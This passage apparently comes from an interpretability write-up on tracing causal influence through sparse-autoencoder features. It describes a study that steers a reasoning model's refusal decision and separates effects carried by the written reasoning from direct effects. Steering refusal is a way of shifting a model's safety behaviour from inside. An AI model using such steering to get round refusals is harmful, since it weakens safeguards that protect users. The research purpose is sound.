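The product is large only if the feature responds to the injection and the output responds to the feature. The sum has to cover a complete cut, which is a set of features and SAE errors that all of the injection's influence must pass through, with none feeding another. If one fed another, the sum would count the same influence more than once as the signal passed from layer to layer. The researchers added up the effects over the full range of injection strengths to allow for nonlinear responses.

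The same gate at layer 45 stood out in the resulting map, which agrees with the ablations. Like ordinary attribution, the method gives high scores to features that carry the answer, so it complements the order test but does not replace it.

### When the effect passes through written reasoning

For a model that reasons in writing, B can be the text itself. A change to an early feature may affect the answer directly, or it may alter what the model writes and so change the answer through the text. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these paths in a reasoning model by steering its decision whether to refuse a request under different conditions:

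| Steering | Written reasoning | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| On | Kept from the unsteered run | Effect with the text held |
| On | Regenerated under steering | Total effect |
| Off | Taken from the steered run | Effect of the changed text alone |
| On | Removed | Effect with no reasoning to support or oppose it |

Steering had the largest effect when the model could rewrite its reasoning and the smallest when the researchers kept the original text. The rewritten text still produced about half of the total effect after they switched steering off. Much of the influence therefore passed through the text, but neither the text nor steering alone reproduced the full effect.

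Removing the reasoning gave a result between those of the other two steered conditions. The original text had apparently made the original decision harder to change. Removing the text therefore measures something different from holding it fixed, and would have given a much larger estimate of the direct effect.

The study covers one model and 100 requests, and Yang and colleagues caution that they did not identify which parts of the reasoning affected the decision. The steering also applied to every token, including those in the answer, so the effect that remained when the text was held fixed may come partly from steering directly making certain words in the answer more likely.

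Even when the words of the reasoning are kept fixed, steering changes how the model processes them, and later tokens can draw on the altered activations. To prevent this as well, a researcher would have to restore the activations at the reasoning tokens from the unsteered run. Comparing the result with a run that fixes only the text would show how much of the effect depends on what the model wrote and how much on how it processed those words.
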